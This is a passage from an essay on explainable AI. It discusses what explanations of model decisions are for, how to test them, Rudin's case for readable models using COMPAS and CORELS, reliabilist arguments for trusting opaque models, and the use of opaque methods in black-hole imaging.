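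Some purposes are easier to serve at different times. Asking people for their own judgement before they see the model takes little effort, and it may explain why the clear model did no harm in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and others in which designs that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked those designs less, which may be why developers seldom use them. Courts and accident investigators separate purposes more strictly by keeping an inquiry into causes apart from the lawsuit over blame.

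### Letting people ask

A conversation could replace the fixed text. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that people often can't see an explanation's limits from the explanation itself. For example, Ana can't tell from a list of Shapley values that they depend on a reference applicant. The paper proposes conversational guidance to correct people who read more into an explanation than it supports.

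Ana could also ask the kind of "what if" questions that Huang and Grote propose. The system should run the model to answer each one, because a plausible answer that a chatbot composes from an old explanation might also be unfaithful to the model.

But Ana still has to think of asking about her postcode, and after reading that her debts are too high, she will probably ask how much she must pay off. Sending a list of all the model's inputs with the refusal would at least tell her that it used her postcode. An auditor needs less prompting and can ask thousands of questions, so asking the system questions may be the best of the remedies for audits.

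### A stated purpose and a matching test

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should specify what an explanation is for and then test whether it serves that purpose. Few currently do. They used an AI model to answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers and agreed with 88%. Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorem, since a simple method designed to answer a precise question can outperform a sophisticated one designed without a specific question in mind.

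Each purpose of Ana's letter could have its own test. If the letter is advice, the lender can lower her debt in the model to see whether she passes, then check a year later whether people who followed such advice got their loans. If it is a notice of the main reasons, an inspector can recalculate their ranking using the lender's declared reference applicant. If it is evidence for an audit, the auditor can change the postcodes on past applications and count how many decisions change. A court's question about who included the postcode needs no such test, because the answer is in the company's records.

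Stating the purpose would also warn readers against using an explanation for something else. Ana's letter could state that it names the factor that lowered her score most, and that other factors might also have changed the decision. Passing one test is not evidence that an explanation will pass the others. For example, some tools for reading a model's activations helped investigators in auditing games but did not improve predictions of natural behaviour.

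An explanation can pass a test for its stated purpose and still harm another purpose. The clear two-feature model would have passed any test of whether people could predict it, and only the apartment with three bathrooms revealed the harm. The lender should therefore also test for side effects, for example by giving the letter about debt to one group of refused applicants and a bare refusal to another, then counting how many in each group ask what else the model used. If the letter stops people from asking, it may be good advice, but it makes the decision harder to contest.

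## When can an opaque model be used without an explanation?

A lender that struggles to write an honest letter about an opaque model could instead switch to a model simple enough for Ana to read, or keep the opaque one and show that it works without explaining it. Both options have well-known defenders, who think poorly of after-the-fact explanations.

### Three rules against 130 factors

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for readable models wherever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She objects mainly that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a person reading it can't tell whether her own case is in that 10%.

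A stand-in can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial program that many American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in could pick up race even if COMPAS calculates its scores from age and record alone. (This does not make its scores fair.)

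COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person, and its formula is secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, looked for a simpler model using records from Broward County, Florida. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of if–then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda K$$

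where *K* is the number of rules and λ is the penalty for each one. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. The program therefore calculates the lowest total that any list with a given beginning could reach, and drops that beginning if it has already found a complete list that does better. It usually finds the best list in seconds. Within about ten minutes it can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. One of its lists predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years, using the first line that applies:

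| Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 and male | Will reoffend |
| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences | Will reoffend |
| More than three earlier offences | Will reoffend |
| Anyone else | Will not reoffend |

Rule lists like this were right 66.5% of the time on average for people whose records the program had not used, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is negligible. Rudin's point is that COMPAS's secrecy and its hundred or so extra facts did not make it more accurate.

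The extra facts also create more opportunities for mistakes. Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and have sometimes determined bail decisions. If a clerk gets each of 130 entries wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error on a form is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

With three entries it would be about 3%.

The comparison is strong evidence against COMPAS, but it gives little reason to use either model, because both are wrong about a third of the time. A reader can also object to the list without using an explanation method, because it predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend, but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Other problems can't be found by reading the rules. Angelino and colleagues found that their lists and COMPAS both wrongly predict reoffending more often for Black people, which someone had to discover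 by counting the errors because the rules never mention race.

### Where a simple model may not exist

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and debts. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more, because the team could spot errors in the data, fix them and train again. The team's most accurate models were short ones it had improved this way.

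Others think that accuracy and readability do conflict in some fields. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that in medicine and elsewhere, choosing a readable model may mean choosing a less accurate one, and that it is better to face this trade-off than to rely on after-the-fact explanations. *Justifiability and AI* adds that simple models are hard to build for text and images, and that an equally good simple model may not always exist. A short rule about pixels has little chance of recognising a tumour, because a single pixel, unlike a debt, means nothing on its own. Rudin believes that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but this is weaker than the interpretability of a three-rule model, which a person can check by hand. No model that short can do the work of a chatbot.

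Her argument is therefore strongest for lenders and courts, which mostly use tables of facts. It seems fair to expect them to try a readable model first and to justify a black box by how much accuracy it adds. The readable model also has to be short enough for its readers to follow, since people in the apartment experiment predicted worse with eight visible features than with none.

### The argument from reliability

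The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients with treatments based on persuasive theories. London concludes that clinical trials are a better guide than theories, and that people should judge medical AI by how well it performs in tests.

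Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) and Maya Krishnan (2020) connect this idea to *reliabilism*, a theory of when a belief is justified. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews all three arguments. They come to roughly this:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs often enough, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works.
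2. Experts can measure how often a model is right by comparing its outputs with what turns out to be true.
3. If the model is right often enough, people can be justified in believing its outputs without knowing how it works.
4. People therefore do not need an explanation in order to trust it.

Durán and Jongsma add that an explanation method would not help, because a user has no more reason to trust the method than to trust the model. Checking the method would require another method, and so on. Buijsman answers that most explanation methods are not black boxes themselves, and that counterfactuals and heatmaps correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. He is right about counterfactuals, since anyone with access to the model can check one by changing the input and running the model again, without needing another explanation method. But his claim is too strong for heatmaps, because some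 hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights.

Buijsman also objects that aspirin is a poor comparison. Aspirin does not decide anything, and the doctor who prescribes it can justify the choice by saying that it has worked for similar patients. A diagnostic model replaces part of the doctor's judgement, so it is more like an MRI scanner, whose workings engineers can explain. This objection only partly succeeds, because a doctor who relies on a tested model can also say that it has worked for similar patients. If that is a good enough reason for prescribing lithium, it should give some support to using the model.

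The argument also depends on who does the testing. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, observe that people may trust a model because of its past performance or because of the reputation of those who promote it, but only past performance is evidence that the model works. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want qualified experts to check AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify the systems that pass. An institution would then vouch for a system's reliability, much as drug regulators do for medicines.

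### What a good test record leaves out

A test shows how well a model works only under the conditions tested. The networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays lost about half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's inputs vary with the X-ray machines, patients and record-keeping, and developers often retrain a model after testing it. A certificate therefore needs to state which version of the model and which conditions it covers, and someone has to keep checking that the model still works.

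A model that is reliable on average can also work badly for a particular group. Suppose an opaque model decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 95% of them right. If 250 of its 500 mistakes are among the 500 self-employed applicants, the model is no better than a coin toss for them, while it is right more than 97% of the time for everyone else. Testing the model separately on self-employed applicants would reveal this, but someone would have to think of testing that group.

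Buijsman expects Krishnan to object that software can flag unusual cases without explaining the model. Buijsman replies that such software cannot distinguish the unusual cases a model handles sensibly from those it gets badly wrong. Knowing how the model reached its answer might help, if the user knows enough about the subject to judge. He admits that experiments are needed to show whether people catch more mistakes this way. The experiments so far give him little support, since adding explanations to AI advice barely improved people's accuracy.

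His objection is stronger when a person complains about their own case. If a clerk mistypes Ben's postcode and he is refused as a result, the refusal is wrong however reliable the model is. Telling him that 95% of the model's decisions are right does not help him find the error. Krishnan would address discrimination by examining outcomes and training data, which works well for a regulator with thousands of decisions to compare, but Ben has only his own.

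### Which decisions need an explanation?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues that particular decisions need explaining because of the harm they might do. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks demanding that AI be explainable in general is as odd as demanding it of children. Institutions should therefore first work out which decisions require reasons, and then not use opaque models to make them. On this view, a lender has to defend its choice to use a black box for refusing loans, and Robbins thinks it cannot.

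This leaves many uses for opaque models. Robbins describes one that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He says the model cannot cause harm, because an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than before, but he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume that no alert means no cardiac arrest. The better defence is that the model's benefits are large and measurable.

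Robbins also argues that explainable machine learning is self-defeating, because anyone able to judge an explanation must know which reasons are acceptable, and could therefore write the rules by hand instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write rules. Most of us, for example, can tell whether someone is driving well, though nobody could write out everything a good driver does. The lender's case suggests a simpler answer, which is that knowing race is an unacceptable reason for refusing a loan doesn't tell anyone how to predict who will repay.

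In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that the need for an explanation depends on whether people can check the output independently. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is right, so the patient has no ethical need for an explanation. No such check can show that a hiring model picked the best candidate, because a rejected applicant might have been better. People need to evaluate the reasons for such decisions. Robbins thinks that current explanation methods cannot supply those reasons, and that institutions should therefore avoid using black boxes for these decisions.

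The distinction is useful, but a biopsy checks less than Robbins suggests. Doctors take one when the model flags a possible cancer. If the model wrongly classifies a cancer as harmless, there may be no biopsy to correct it. Robbins's earlier paper reports that a mole classifier performed poorly on dark skin, and patients whose cancers it missed would learn of the error late. Lenders have the same problem, because they see whether approved applicants repay but seldom learn whether the people they refused would have. To make a model's outputs checkable, an institution also has to check a sample of the negative ones.

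Robbins also goes too far in denying that explanations of unverifiable decisions have any ethical value. If changing the postcode in Ana's application changed the decision, that would reveal one questionable influence, which she could cite in a complaint. Other influences might remain hidden. Robbins is right that a model can use combinations of inputs that nobody recognises as a proxy for race, and no explanation method can rule them all out.

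### Opaque steps in science

Scientists usually want to understand the world more than the model, which affects how much a model's opacity matters to them. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the understanding people can gain from a model is limited by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than by the model's complexity. Suppose one opaque model detects cancer in pictures of moles and another is supposed to detect dishonesty in pictures of faces. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the first model can add to what they know. Without similar evidence about faces, the second would teach us nothing about dishonesty, even if we could fully understand how it worked.

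Doboszewski and Elder (2026) build on this idea in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, using examples that include a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images. More than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a neural network. The network proposed 2,487 more, and scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the network worked, because people could recognise a trail by eye. But nearly a third of the network's proposals were not confirmed, so confidence in the results rests on the whole procedure, not on the network alone.

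Imaging a black hole is harder because nobody can check the image against the object itself. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into the equivalent of one dish as wide as the Earth. The large gaps between the dishes leave missing data that software has to fill in, and many different images fit the data that exist. The astronomers therefore produced images with several methods and trusted only the features on which the methods agreed. They accepted the ring, for example, but not the exact positions of the bright spots on it. These images did not use machine learning, but it is tempting for future ones because analysis is slow. An image published in 2025 used observations from 2021.

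Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for trusting an opaque method in astronomy. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should track any bias their choices introduce. They should also test the method on objects astronomers have already studied by other means. If it passes, they can use it to monitor those objects. For new findings, such as finer detail than before, its results must also agree with those of independent methods.

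The hardest part of checking an opaque model against another method is ensuring that the two are independent. If two methods each go wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, but if they share an assumption, both can be wrong whenever that assumption is false. A method called PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images how fine detail usually goes with coarse detail, and used this to produce a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was sharper by a factor of two. But its makers chose the simulations partly on the basis of earlier results from the same observations, so agreement with those results is weaker confirmation than it seems. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the extra detail is unreliable.

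Inspecting how PRIMO works would not solve this, because the problem is in the simulations. PRIMO's current version is not a neural network and is already fairly transparent. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no single simulation satisfies all eleven constraints from observations, and astronomers cannot tell which assumption is responsible. A similar problem arose in cosmology, where a model estimated the density of matter in simulated universes to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, possibly because it had learned about the simulation software instead of the universe.

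The case supports the reliability argument well for science, where independent methods exist and people can wait until the results agree. It does not carry over to courts and lenders. Doboszewski and Elder say there are good reasons to prefer readable models for decisions like those made with COMPAS, since defendants may have a right to know the reasons for the decision.

### What can replace an explanation?

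How well these alternatives work depends on why someone wanted an explanation in the first place.

| Purpose | Testing | A readable model | Institutional safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes, for people who can run the model | Yes, if it is short | Partly, if someone will run the model for them |
| Diagnosis | Finds many faults but not their causes | Largely | No |
| Blame | No | No | For compensation, but not for deciding who was at fault |
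| Justification | For the general use of a model, but not for one decision | Shows the causes but not whether they are acceptable | Partly, through review |
| Aesthetic pleasure | No | Only about the model | No |

*Prediction* is the easiest purpose to serve without an explanation. A developer can run the model, and Ana could work out her next result from a short published rule. Predicting a large model's behavior is hard in situations nobody has tried, because there is no test result or short rule to consult.

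For *diagnosis*, testing is necessary but often insufficient, because a model can pass ordinary tests by using a spurious cue. A readable model is the best substitute for an explanation, as the asthma rule showed. Where only a black box can do the job, developers still need explanations to suggest what to test, although an automated search over many changes to the input may increasingly serve that purpose.

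An institution can settle part of the question of blame by deciding in advance who pays for harm. A patient dropped by a care robot could then receive compensation even if nobody explains why the robot dropped them. Deciding whether the robot's maker was careless still requires knowing what happened and what the maker knew. Much of that information comes from company records, which would be needed even if people could understand the model.

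Trials, separate tests for different groups and an independent regulator can provide *justification* for using a model in general, but not for refusing Ana in particular, and the law often entitles her to reasons anyway. If a loan officer decided her case afresh, without seeing the model's score, and explained the decision, that would come close to replacing the model's reasons, because Ana would have a decision that someone can defend. But she still wouldn't know why the model refused her, and if it penalises applicants from her neighbourhood, it would keep doing so to everyone who doesn't appeal.

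Nothing on the list replaces an explanation for people who want the pleasure of understanding. A computer-checked proof is about as reliable as a result can be, but mathematicians still wanted to know why the theorem was true. People can see how a readable model works without necessarily learning why the things it predicts happen. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists are not causal models, so reading all three rules doesn't tell someone why young men reoffend.
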